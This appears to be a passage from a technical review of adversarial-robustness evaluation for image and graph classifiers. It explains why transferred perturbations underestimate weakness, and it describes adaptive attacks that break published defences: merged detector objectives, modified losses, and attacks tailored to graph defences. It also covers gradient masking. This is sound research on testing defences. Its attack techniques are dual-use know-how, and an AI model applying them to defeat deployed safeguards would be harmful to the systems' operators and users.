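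In larger networks, the calculated ranges can be far too wide. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example in which a pair of numbers is repeatedly rotated and shrunk. The true values stay within a fixed limit, but the calculated ranges eventually grow by about 20% at each step. An input without a certificate may therefore still be robust.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) points out that one counterexample refutes a certificate. A reported robust accuracy of, say, 42% already allows for failures on 58% of inputs, so one counterexample can't refute it.

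Upper and lower bounds together can narrow robust accuracy to a small range. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be easy to certify. At 8/255, they certified 35.84% of the test images, and the classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.69%, so its robust accuracy lies between those two figures, which are less than one point apart. They trained it with the help of a second network, which had learned from adversarial examples and scored 41.99% under AutoAttack. The second network may well be more robust, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images they tried within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so they list the network's certified accuracy as approximately zero.

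## Why perturbations carry over to some models and not others

A fixed set gives a tight bound on robust accuracy only if the saved perturbations damage the target nearly as much as the worst perturbations for that target would. In the linear example, the source's perturbation did a third of the possible damage to one target and none to the other. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives an approximate formula for this fraction of the possible damage that also applies to nonlinear models.

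### How far the target's loss rises

Let L_s and L_t be the losses of the source and the target on an input x with its correct label, and let ∇L_s and ∇L_t be their gradients with respect to the input. If the perturbation δ is small, the target's loss changes almost linearly:

$$L_t(x+\delta) \approx L_t(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla L_t$$

The attacker doesn't have ∇L_t, so they choose the δ that makes δ · ∇L_s as large as possible. If the budget ε limits the Euclidean length of δ, the best choice points along the source's gradient and uses the whole budget:

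$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla L_s}{\lVert \nabla L_s \rVert_2}$$

Putting this δ into the first formula gives the rise in the target's loss:

$$\Delta L_t \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla L_s \cdot \nabla L_t}{\lVert \nabla L_s \rVert_2} = \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla L_t \rVert_2 \cos\varphi$$

Here φ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the source's gradient cancels, so only its direction matters. In a white-box attack the source is the target, so cos φ is 1 and the loss rises by ε‖∇L_t‖₂, the most the approximation allows. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box increase in loss that a transfer attack achieves. The target's loss doesn't change if the gradients are at right angles, and it falls if the cosine is negative.

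For the two linear classifiers, take the loss to be minus the score of the correct class, as Demontis and colleagues do. The gradients for a positive input are then the weights with their signs reversed. The source's weights are (1, 1, 1, 1) and the first target's are (2, 2, −1, −1), so

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{2+2-1-1}{\sqrt{4}\,\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32$$

The earlier example used an ℓ∞ limit, under which the target's loss rises by ε sign(∇L_s) · ∇L_t and the largest possible rise is ε‖∇L_t‖₁. For the first target, the loss rises by a third of the maximum, a fraction close to the cosine. For the second target, both the fraction and the cosine are zero.

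### Gradient size, alignment and a stable source

Demontis and colleagues explain transfer with three factors. The size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the source's gradient, measured by the cosine, both appear in the formula. The third factor is the variability of the source's loss, meaning how much the loss at a given point changes when the source is retrained on a different sample of data. Variability matters because an attack with many steps can reach a peak in the source's loss that exists only because of the particular training examples, and the target is unlikely to have the same peak.

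They tested all three on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 digits and repeated the experiment ten times with new splits. Each kind of classifier had two versions, one with strong regularisation (a penalty on complexity) and one with little or none. The strongly regularised targets had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under direct attack. The strongly regularised sources had more stable losses, and their perturbations fooled other models more often on average. Both differences were statistically significant for every kind of classifier the team could attack using gradients. The advantage of strongly regularised sources also appeared when the sources had only a fifth of the training data.

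As the formula predicts, the better aligned a source and a target were, as measured by their cosine, the closer the error under transfer came to the error under direct attack. But the cosine gives only a fraction of the white-box damage. If that damage is very small, the transferred attack may not change any labels, even when the cosine is high. Gradient sizes are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all, but it was not the most vulnerable model.

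Perturbations can also carry over to models that have no gradients. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were easy to fool with perturbed digits. One tree, for example, checked whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Because the perturbation changed nearly every pixel, it was likely to cross some threshold on every path through a tree. In a second experiment, on Android malware, the attacker could add at most 30 features to each app, and random forests resisted much better because a few changes are unlikely to affect all the trees.

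### Where the linear approximation fails

The formula uses gradients at the original input, but PGD can end far outside the region where those gradients are accurate. Mądry and colleagues found that successful perturbations became less correlated with the original gradient as the budget grew, and that some pointed partly against it.

In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) studied input diversity, a common addition to transfer attacks that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. They tested whether the alignment of source and target gradients predicted which images it changed the outcome for on the target model. Alignment at the clean image had no significant association with this in any of eight source–target pairs. Alignment averaged over the attack's ten steps had a significant association in all eight, although the median correlation was only 0.22.

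Higher alignment doesn't guarantee better transfer, even when researchers measure it throughout the attack. In an experiment on radar signals, *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) compares several attacks and finds that one had a higher gradient cosine than another in almost all of its later steps but fooled the target less often. In attacks that corrupt training data, Demontis and colleagues found some cases where examples made on another model did more damage than examples made on the target itself. The formula rules this out, because no cosine exceeds 1. They suggest that a smoother source model can lead the attacker to a better peak in the target's loss.

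### Why minimal perturbations transfer badly

Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation that fools the source model. Others use the whole perturbation budget to make the source as confident as possible in a wrong answer. Demontis and colleagues chose the second approach because high-confidence examples are more likely to fool other models. A minimal perturbation ends just past the source's decision boundary, and the target's boundary is usually in a different place, so the perturbation may not cross it.

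Suppose an input to the linear classifiers scores 0.2 on the source and 0.15 on the first target. Lowering each of its four values by 0.05 brings the source's score to zero, which changes the source's label. The target's score falls by 0.1 and stays positive at 0.05. If the attacker uses the whole budget and lowers each value by 0.1, the target's score falls to −0.05 and its label changes too. Both attacks move the input in the same direction, so the cosine is the same.

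*FlyHack* (2026) measures transfer between 50 models of the fly's visual system. Perturbations scaled to the smallest size that fooled the source model fooled other models in the group 15% of the time. Perturbations with a fixed budget did so 61% of the time, even though the average cosine between the models' gradients was only 0.14. For ordinary convolutional networks of equal size, the average cosine was slightly negative (−0.08), but fixed-budget perturbations still transferred half the time, though that figure is based on only 24 outcomes. Even so, the results show that a low cosine at the clean input does not rule out transfer.

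### One robust network, several sources

Mądry and colleagues also trained networks of the same design as the robust CIFAR-10 classifier already described, on ordinary images and on FGSM examples. They made independent copies of each network to use as sources for the attacks. Every attack in the table is 7-step PGD with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and the figures are the share of images that the target classified correctly.

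| Target | Clean images | Set from undefended copy | Set from FGSM-trained copy | Set from PGD-trained copy | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 79.7% | 4.1% |
| FGSM-trained | 90.3% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| PGD-trained | 87.3% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 64.2% | 50.0% |

The PGD-trained network is only partly robust, and a 20-step direct attack makes it misclassify more than half of all images. The test set generated against its undefended copy causes less than 4% of the accuracy drop from the direct attack, so a tester who had only that set would wrongly conclude that the network had almost no weakness left. The set generated against the PGD-trained copy, with the same budget and number of steps, causes 62% of the drop from the direct attack.

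The target is the same network each time, so differences in its gradient size can't explain these three scores. The difference must come from the source network, and the simplest explanation is how closely its gradients align with the target's. In a direct attack, the cosine between the two is 1 at the start. A second network with the same robust training has gradients that point partly the same way as the target's, while an undefended network's gradients have little alignment with them.

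The undefended target gives the opposite result, as the undefended copy's perturbations fooled it on every image. Here gradient size helps the attacker. If a direct attack could fool a network with a tenth of the budget, then under the linear approximation a transfer attack with the full budget would succeed with a cosine of just 0.1. Robust training removes this margin, so a poorly aligned perturbation no longer works. The direct attack left the undefended target with 4.1% accuracy, so the copy's set was slightly more damaging, which is another result that the linear formula doesn't allow.

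The FGSM-trained network is an extreme case of a misleading score. It correctly classified 56.5% of the adversarial images generated against the undefended copy, but none when PGD attacked it directly.

The gap between transferred and direct attacks is smaller in percentage points on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' robust digit classifier, tested at ε = 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, had 98.8% accuracy on clean images, 95.7% on PGD examples from a second robust copy and 89.3% under direct PGD with the same number of steps and restarts. They report no score for an undefended source. The copy's examples caused about a third of the accuracy loss that the direct attack caused, so they revealed a smaller share of the weakness than the robust copy's examples did on CIFAR-10.

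### Measuring the alignment

Mądry and colleagues measured gradient angles on handwritten digits but not for the CIFAR-10 networks, so alignment is an inference for the latter. They trained the same network twice from different random starting points and compared the two gradients for each test image. With ordinary training, the gradients were somewhat correlated, whereas gradients for random pairs of images were not. After FGSM training, the correlation between the two copies was much weaker, and accuracy on transferred examples was higher. The target's loss also rose later and less along the path from the clean image to the perturbed one.

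This supports the link between alignment and transfer, but it doesn't test a robust network against an undefended one. FGSM training is also a poor substitute for PGD training, as the table shows.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared adversarial examples from undefended and robust models on ImageNet. They used 500 photographs that all their classifiers labelled correctly and a perturbation budget of 4/255. PGD examples from an undefended ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of the images, even though the two networks have the same architecture. Examples from three other robust networks, all with different architectures, fooled it on 6.8% to 7.4%, and a direct attack fooled it on 32.2%.

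To measure alignment, Wang and colleagues labelled each colour value in an image by whether increasing it raises a network's loss, lowers it, or has almost no effect. They then computed the cosine between different networks' maps of these labels. It was near zero between undefended and robust networks and consistently positive between robust ones, which matches the pattern in the transfer results. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) similarly reports that, among vision networks used as models of the brain, the directions to which robust networks were most sensitive overlapped with one another, but only modestly with those of standard networks.

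Undefended networks don't always share weaknesses either. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the maps of undefended networks with different architectures also had near-zero similarity, and PGD examples from ResNet-50 fooled the other three networks on only 2.8% of images on average. Mądry and colleagues' two undefended networks had the same architecture, and the perturbation budget was twice as large.

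Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect for purifiers, which clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it, as the 2017 denoiser did. They tested eight, each in front of the same undefended ResNet-50. PGD examples computed on the bare classifier fooled the eight systems on an average of 16% of images. Examples computed through a ninth purifier and the classifier together fooled them on 79%, although the attack never used the gradients of the purifiers under test. One of the eight, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and removes it with an image-generating model. The system with DiffPure misclassified 4.8% of clean images, 6.0% of the adversarial images computed on the bare classifier and 63.6% of those computed through the ninth purifier, so a test using only the bare classifier's images would have missed most of its vulnerability.

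All these systems used the same classifier, which could explain some of the transfer. Wang and colleagues argue that the shared classifier can't explain all of it, because examples computed through a simple blurring filter fooled DiffPure on only 7.4% of images. For examples to transfer well, the source model had to include a purifier that behaved similarly to DiffPure.

### What makes a good source

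Adversarial examples generated against robust networks often transfer well, but the evidence is mixed. In *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), robust ImageNet classifiers averaged 48% accuracy on examples generated against undefended models and 13% on examples generated against robust ones. However, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) finds no clear correlation, across 68 defended CIFAR-10 models, between a model's robustness and how well examples generated against it transfer.

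Jiang and Chen found that perturbations from robust sources carried over to undefended targets better than those from an undefended source on ImageNet, but worse on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, the targets misclassified 76.0% of images from a robust source and 44.0% from an undefended one. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they misclassified 29.1% and 24.9% of images from two robust sources and 83.9% from an undefended one. The CIFAR-10 result agrees with Mądry and colleagues' table, where the undefended network withstood most perturbations from the robust copy. The experiments used different networks and budgets as well as different images, so they don't show which of these explains the opposite results.

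Jiang and Chen's ImageNet results fit the idea that perturbations transfer better when the source model's gradients are stable. They compared each model's gradients at slightly different versions of the same image. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the robust source scored 0.98 and the undefended ResNet-50 scored 0.64. Adding input diversity, which averages out some of the noise in a gradient, raised the undefended source's success rate from 44.0% to 58.6%. The robust source had little noise to remove, and its success rate fell from 76.0% to 65.7%. A test set made from a robust source would therefore be weaker with input diversity than without it.

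Similarity between networks can also help predict transfer. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares the internal representations of many convolutional networks and reports that a decision tree could predict transfer success with over 90% accuracy for some types of attack. But perturbations can also transfer between networks with different internals. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that two networks can compute exactly the same function with different internal representations. Any perturbed input that fools one must then fool the other, even though a perturbation applied to one network's internal representations usually would not transfer to the other's.

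*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) compares 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces, which combine six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. The study generated adversarial examples against each detector, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested them on all the others. It used a version of AutoAttack and a second attack that aims for a set confidence margin and averages over small random rotations, shifts and noise. AutoAttack's success rate was 22 percentage points higher when the two detectors shared the exact network design. For the second attack, shared pretraining and shared training data mattered most, adding 21 and 19 points respectively.

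Averaged over all sources, AutoAttack fooled a detector on 7.2% of the manipulated images it had caught before the attack, and the second attack fooled it on 19.5%. Mamede and colleagues then counted an image as vulnerable if any saved version of it from either attack fooled the detector, leaving out sources that shared the target's design or its full set of manipulated training images. By that count, 64.5% of images were vulnerable. A tester who ran AutoAttack on one randomly chosen source would have missed most of this weakness, even though many of the other sources had perturbations that exposed it.

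## How a defence can score well and still be breakable

A defence can make saved perturbations fail without removing the model's adversarial examples. Researchers who attacked defended models directly have found several ways this can happen, and each needs a different change to the attack.

### A boundary that moves a little

Suppose a classifier labels the input 1.0 correctly but mislabels everything below 0.6. An attacker who can change the input by up to 0.5 finds that 0.59 fools the classifier and saves that input. A defence then shifts the boundary from 0.6 to 0.55. The classifier now labels the saved input correctly, but the attacker can still fool it with 0.54.

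One of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 works much like this. It blurs the image before classification by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. Blurring corrected the classification of 80% of adversarial examples computed on the classifier alone. But averaging neighbouring pixels is the same as adding one more layer to the front of the network, so Carlini and Wagner attacked the blur and the classifier together. The average perturbation needed to fool the combination was no larger than for the classifier alone.

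Mixup Inference, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined in 2020, blends each input with other images and averages the classifier's scores over the blends. Its designers started with a CIFAR-10 classifier that was already somewhat robust, scoring 42.5% under direct attack at 8/255. With blending added, it scored 63.4% on perturbations from an attacker unaware of the defence. The designers also tried an adaptive attack that averaged several perturbations that had each failed, and reported about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues then ran 50 steps of PGD with gradients that passed through the blending, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, which reduced the apparent gain from 21 points to about one.

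Another of the thirteen defences compresses an image with a Fourier-type transform and rebuilds it, to protect against attackers who change a limited number of pixels. Its designers reported over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 pixels changed, using adversarial examples generated against the base classifier alone. That figure was implausible because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a digit differently. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the transform and classifier together, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model.

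### The traces of one attack

A detector can also learn what the output of a particular attack looks like. One of the ten detectors, a neural network that reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, caught 99% of adversarial examples from FGSM and another simple attack. Carlini and Wagner then trained and tested it on examples from their own stronger attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. These examples were also made without trying to fool the detector, but the best version they could train caught only 81% of them and rejected 28% of natural images.

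Sometimes the trace a detector relies on depends on the dataset. Another detector looked for unusually large values in the principal components that contribute little to natural images. It worked on handwritten digits because their border pixels are almost always zero and typical attacks make them slightly positive. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images in these components.

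The Odds are Odd describes a later detector that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores shift too much. The paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD makes the model abnormally confident, while attacks that minimise the perturbation stop so close to the boundary that noise often changes the label. To avoid both signs, they took a natural image from another class and used PGD to make the adversarial example's class scores match it. The detector caught 17% of these examples, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of them.

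### Putting the detector into the objective

If a detector is a separate network, an attack on the classifier alone never has to get past it. Carlini and Wagner solved this by merging the two networks into one function. Let Z_F(x) be the classifier's raw scores for its N classes, and let Z_D(x) be the detector's score, which is positive when it judges the input adversarial. The merged function G keeps the classifier's N scores as they are and adds a last entry for one extra class, "adversarial":

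$$G_{N+1}(x) = M(x) + Z_D(x)\,M(x)$$

Here M(x) is the highest of the classifier's N scores.

When Z_D(x) is positive, the last entry is larger than the classifier's highest score (provided that score is positive), so G outputs "adversarial". When Z_D(x) is negative, G outputs the classifier's usual label. The attacker can run an ordinary attack on G, targeting a wrong label among the first N classes, and any input that succeeds fools both networks.

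One detector of this kind caught 98% of adversarial digits generated against the classifier alone. The attack on G succeeded every time, and the average Euclidean size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Against the detector that reads inner layers, the perturbation grew from 0.169 to 0.227 on CIFAR-10 and was still invisible.

Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who can't see the trained defence. They trained two copies of a digit classifier that had an eleventh class for adversarial examples, each on a separate half of the data. Examples computed on one copy fooled the other 98% of the time, with perturbations only 4% larger than the same procedure needed on undefended models. This is also a transfer attack, but its source model includes the defence.

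Merging doesn't always work. The hardest of the ten detectors to defeat runs the classifier 30 times with some of its units randomly switched off, and rejects the input if the outputs vary too much. It caught 75% of adversarial digits and 95% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images when the attacker was unaware of it, and still caught 60% of the examples from an attack on a merged function. Gradient descent works badly on that function because the measure of variation depends on probabilities that can differ by several orders of magnitude. Carlini and Wagner replaced the objective with the sum of the ordinary attack losses over several fixed versions of the random network. An example that fools all of those versions will probably fool the rest, so the outputs will vary little. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but the perturbations had to be nearly twice as large on digits and about five times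 as large on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they hadn't completely broken.

### Replacing the loss

Even an attack with full access to the defended model can pursue the wrong goal. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied a defence that gives each of K classes a "dummy" partner, so that the network has 2K outputs. Training steers adversarial examples of class y into its dummy, y + K, and a final step converts the dummy back to y. A standard attack tries to push the score z_y below some other score. The easiest way to do that is to raise the dummy's score, and the system then still gives the correct answer. To cause a real error, the attacker needs

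$$\max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i \;>\; \max(z_y,\, z_{y+K})$$

Yu and colleagues wrote an attack whose loss pushes down the scores of both y and its dummy, giving more weight to whichever is higher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defended model's accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under the new attack.

Tramèr and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in a defence that pairs a classifier with one adversarially trained detector per class. An attacker has to fool only the detector for the label that the classifier outputs. The designers' adaptive attack maximised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors, so it could waste effort on a detector for some other label. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class separately and kept the best result, which cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

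An attack can use a suitable loss function and still fail because its search is too short. For an ensemble of CIFAR-10 networks trained to disagree with each other, the designers reported 48.4% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.01, using ten steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps and to 7% with three random restarts. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back along the decision boundary, reduced it to zero. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists unverified attack code and uneven computing budgets among the common reasons why robustness tests mislead.

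### Defences that optimise at test time

Some defences run a small optimisation on every input, either to clean the image or to adjust the network before it classifies the image. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine such defences. Several of the designers had tested their defences mainly with perturbations computed on the fixed classifier inside the defence. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255, except where marked. For activation control, the first figure comes from a reproduction of the designers' test.

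| Defence | Designers' test | Re-test | Classifier without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential-equation layer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Activation control (2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient steps against all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Self-supervised purifier | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| One-step purifier | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
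| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purifier | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Generative denoiser | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The last column matters as much as the drop in accuracy. Five of the defences still scored above 40% in the re-test, but all five protect a classifier that was already robust, and none improved on its accuracy. The generative denoiser made the largest improvement, raising an undefended classifier's accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, although classifying an image takes 176 times as long with it.

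A harmful defence can look helpful when it is tested on perturbations computed on the classifier alone. AID-purifier, for example, slightly alters each image to make a second network more likely to classify it as unperturbed. On such perturbations, Croce and colleagues measured 56.0% accuracy with the purifier, nearly seven points higher than the classifier scored under attack without it. When they attacked the purifier and classifier together, accuracy was 43.8%, more than five points lower than without the purifier.

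Croce and colleagues also traced some inflated scores to a software default. AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example, so a set made with it from a robust source model consists mostly of clean images. The differential-equation layer scored 60.9% on a set saved this way. They then used a variant of PGD on the same source model and kept each perturbed image even if it had failed to fool that model. The layer scored 52.2% on this second set.

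### Seven defences for graph networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's features and those of its neighbours. An attacker adds or deletes links, and the budget is the number of links changed. An evasion attack changes the graph after training, while a poisoning attack changes it before training, so that the model learns from the altered graph.

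Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defences by method and chose seven for testing before they ran any experiments. Three of the seven repair the graph:

- Jaccard-GCN deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features.
- SVD-GCN replaces the table of links with a simplified, low-rank version.
- ProGNN learns a corrected graph while it trains.

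GRAND trains on randomly altered copies of the features. The other three change how a node combines information from its neighbours. GNNGuard filters out dissimilar neighbours, RGCN treats features as uncertain quantities, and Soft-Median-GDC replaces the usual average with an approximate median.

At the time, researchers usually tested such defences by attacking a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard undefended model, and giving the altered graph to the defended model. Mujkanovic and colleagues reproduced this procedure and compared it with attacks designed for each defence, using five random splits of each of two citation datasets, Cora ML and Citeseer.

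Each attack was based on how the defence works. If a defence deletes links between dissimilar nodes, the attacker can add links only between nodes similar enough for the filter to keep them. SVD-GCN was harder to attack, because its low-rank approximation discards most of the changes a standard attack makes and gives unstable gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how well each possible link would survive the approximation and used those estimates to weight the attack. This attack mostly connects nodes to ones that have many links, about 20 on average, compared with two or three in the attacks on the other models. On Cora ML, changing 5% of the links after training reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 9%.

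To compare models across attack budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of changed links and measured the area between that curve and the accuracy of a simple network that ignores the links. They scaled the area so that 0 means no better than the simple network and 1 means perfect accuracy. For attacks on single nodes, they used the plain area under the curve. The adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, even though the researchers had tuned the settings of the defences, as well as those of the GCN, for robustness.

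### Reusing graphs made against defended models

Mujkanovic and colleagues also evaluated each model on the graphs made against the others. The table shows the scores for poisoning attacks on Cora ML, with each target model trained on the saved graphs. The third column gives the target's score when the graphs come from the most damaging set, chosen from those made against the other six defended models.

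| Target | Graphs made on undefended GCN | Graphs made on another defended model | Graphs made on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| ProGNN | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The undefended GCN scored 0.12 under attacks designed against it. GNNGuard looks more than twice as robust as the GCN when both are tested on graphs generated against the GCN, but it scores slightly below the GCN when the attack is designed for GNNGuard.

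Graphs made against defended models measured robustness much more accurately. ProGNN was the best source for five of the seven targets. When GNNGuard was the target, ProGNN's graphs exposed about two thirds of the weakness that the GCN's graphs had missed. As with the image purifiers, changes that get past one defence may also get past another, because graph defences often rely on the same signals, such as similarity between neighbours.

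For this reason, Mujkanovic and colleagues released the graphs as a "unit test", a minimum check for new defences. As with any fixed set, a bad result is conclusive evidence that a defence is weak, so testers can rule out some defences without designing a new attack.

SVD-GCN is an example of why a good result proves little. If it had been invented after the release, the collection would have contained no graphs made against it. Its score on the most damaging single source would have been 0.14, slightly better than the undefended GCN's, while its real score is 0.02 or lower. The same problem applies to any new defence, because the attack that suits it best doesn't exist yet. Adding SVD-GCN's graphs to the collection wouldn't help with the next unusual defence either, since they hardly hurt the other models, none of which scored below 0.48 on them.

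Later papers have used results on the collection as evidence of robustness. *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports a new defence's accuracy on the saved graphs relative to a GCN as further support for the defence's robustness. *GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests its defence on attacks from the same collection and describes them as white-box adaptive attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed those attacks against other models, so they are transfer attacks when used on GPromptShield.

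A ready-made collection is appealing because it saves the work of developing an attack for each defence. A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) gives evidence that this work can be partly automated, although Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that it can't be. A language-model agent defeated 18 of 24 image defences rewritten as clean exercises, and 9 of 51 in their original research code. Those results date from early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then.

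### Accuracy that survives an adaptive attack

Some defences keep a good part of their accuracy under direct attack. The most dependable method is adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples computed against it during training. Croce and colleagues started from three publicly available CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for robustness, which scored 63.0%, 59.2% and 45.0% under direct attack at 8/255.

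Adversarial training is also a demanding baseline for more elaborate defences. ME-Net, another of the thirteen defences, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Combined with adversarial training, it scored 32% under the attack by Tramèr and colleagues, while adversarial training alone gives the same network over 40%. They think the attack used during ME-Net's training was too weak to teach the model much. The defence that uses one detector per class has a second version, which dropped from 55% to 37%, again below ordinary adversarial training. Doubling the number of attack steps and adding ten restarts lowered the score by only about one more point, so most of the remaining 37% is probably real.

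According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training scales poorly to large models, doesn't protect against kinds of perturbation that weren't used in training, and lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

Some evidence also suggests that cleaning up an image can help. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, compressed and decompressed each ImageNet photograph before an ordinary ResNet-50 classified it. They compared attacks on the bare classifier with attacks that took the compressor into account, using either its true gradients or those of a second network trained to imitate it. The figures below are accuracy at 8/255 with ten attack steps. "High realism" means the compressor replaces lost information with plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves.

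| Compressor | Clean images | Attack on bare classifier | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 60.8% | 0.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 0.02% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 57.6% | 5.0% |
| HiFiC (high realism) | 61.5% | 56.8% | 6.7% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.1% | 8.6% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 57.4% | 21.2% |

A tester who had only the perturbations generated against the undefended classifier would choose JPEG, which offers almost no protection. The high-realism version of CRDR is the only entry in the table that keeps a substantial share of its accuracy. Räber and colleagues argue that realism is the reason. Images with invented but natural-looking detail stay close to the classifier's training data, and the new detail may hide the perturbation.

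Ten steps is a short attack, though. On a sample of 5,000 images, increasing the attack to 400 steps reduced high-realism CRDR's accuracy from 24.4% to 6.5% at 8/255, and from 36.1% to 19.2% at 4/255. Räber and colleagues compare its ten-step accuracy at 4/255 with 33.2% and 28.0% for two adversarially trained classifiers, but they don't give 400-step figures for the classifiers, so the comparison is weak evidence of which approach is more robust.

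The effect of realism held up better. After 400 steps at 4/255, the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism version kept 17%, so the difference isn't only due to higher clean accuracy. However, high-realism CRDR didn't make already robust classifiers more robust. When Räber and colleagues put it in front of eleven robust classifiers from RobustBench, accuracy fell for all of them.

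## When direct gradient attacks fail and the fixed set is the harder test

In most of the comparisons so far, a direct attack on the defended model lowered its accuracy more than saved images generated against another model did. When the saved images lower accuracy more, something is wrong with the direct attack, because an attacker with full access to a model can do everything an outsider can, including sending it the saved images.

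The two scores also give a lower bound on how often the direct attack missed an adversarial example. Let W be the model's accuracy under the direct attack and F its accuracy on the fixed set, for the same inputs and budget. If F is lower than W, then on at least a fraction W − F of the inputs, the direct attack failed but the saved image fools the model.

The usual cause is gradient masking. Suppose a model takes a single number, scores it by subtracting 0.5, and classifies it as positive if the score is above 0. The attacker may change the input by up to 0.2. The score's gradient is 1, so the attacker lowers a positive input of 0.62 to 0.42, which the model misclassifies. A defence is then added that rounds every input to the nearest tenth. All values close to 0.62 round to 0.6, so the gradient there is 0 and a direct PGD attack starting from 0.62 never moves. But the 0.42 saved from the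 attack on the undefended model rounds to 0.4, which the defended model still misclassifies.

Besides making gradients zero, masking can make them random, too large or too small to use, or ordinary in size but wrong in direction.

### One-step adversarial training

Adversarial training with too simple an attack produces gradients that point the wrong way. Kurakin and others trained the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 on adversarial examples computed in one gradient step. The network then resisted one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Because multi-step attacks transferred poorly between models, Kurakin and others concluded that the network should also withstand attackers who had no access to it.

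Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that it did not. They tested 10,000 images with a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, changing each pixel value by at most 16/256. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified. "One-step-trained" means adversarially trained with this attack.

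| Target | Direct attack | Set from undefended Inception v4 | Set from undefended Inception v3 | Set from undefended Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6% | 43.8% | same network | 42.1% |
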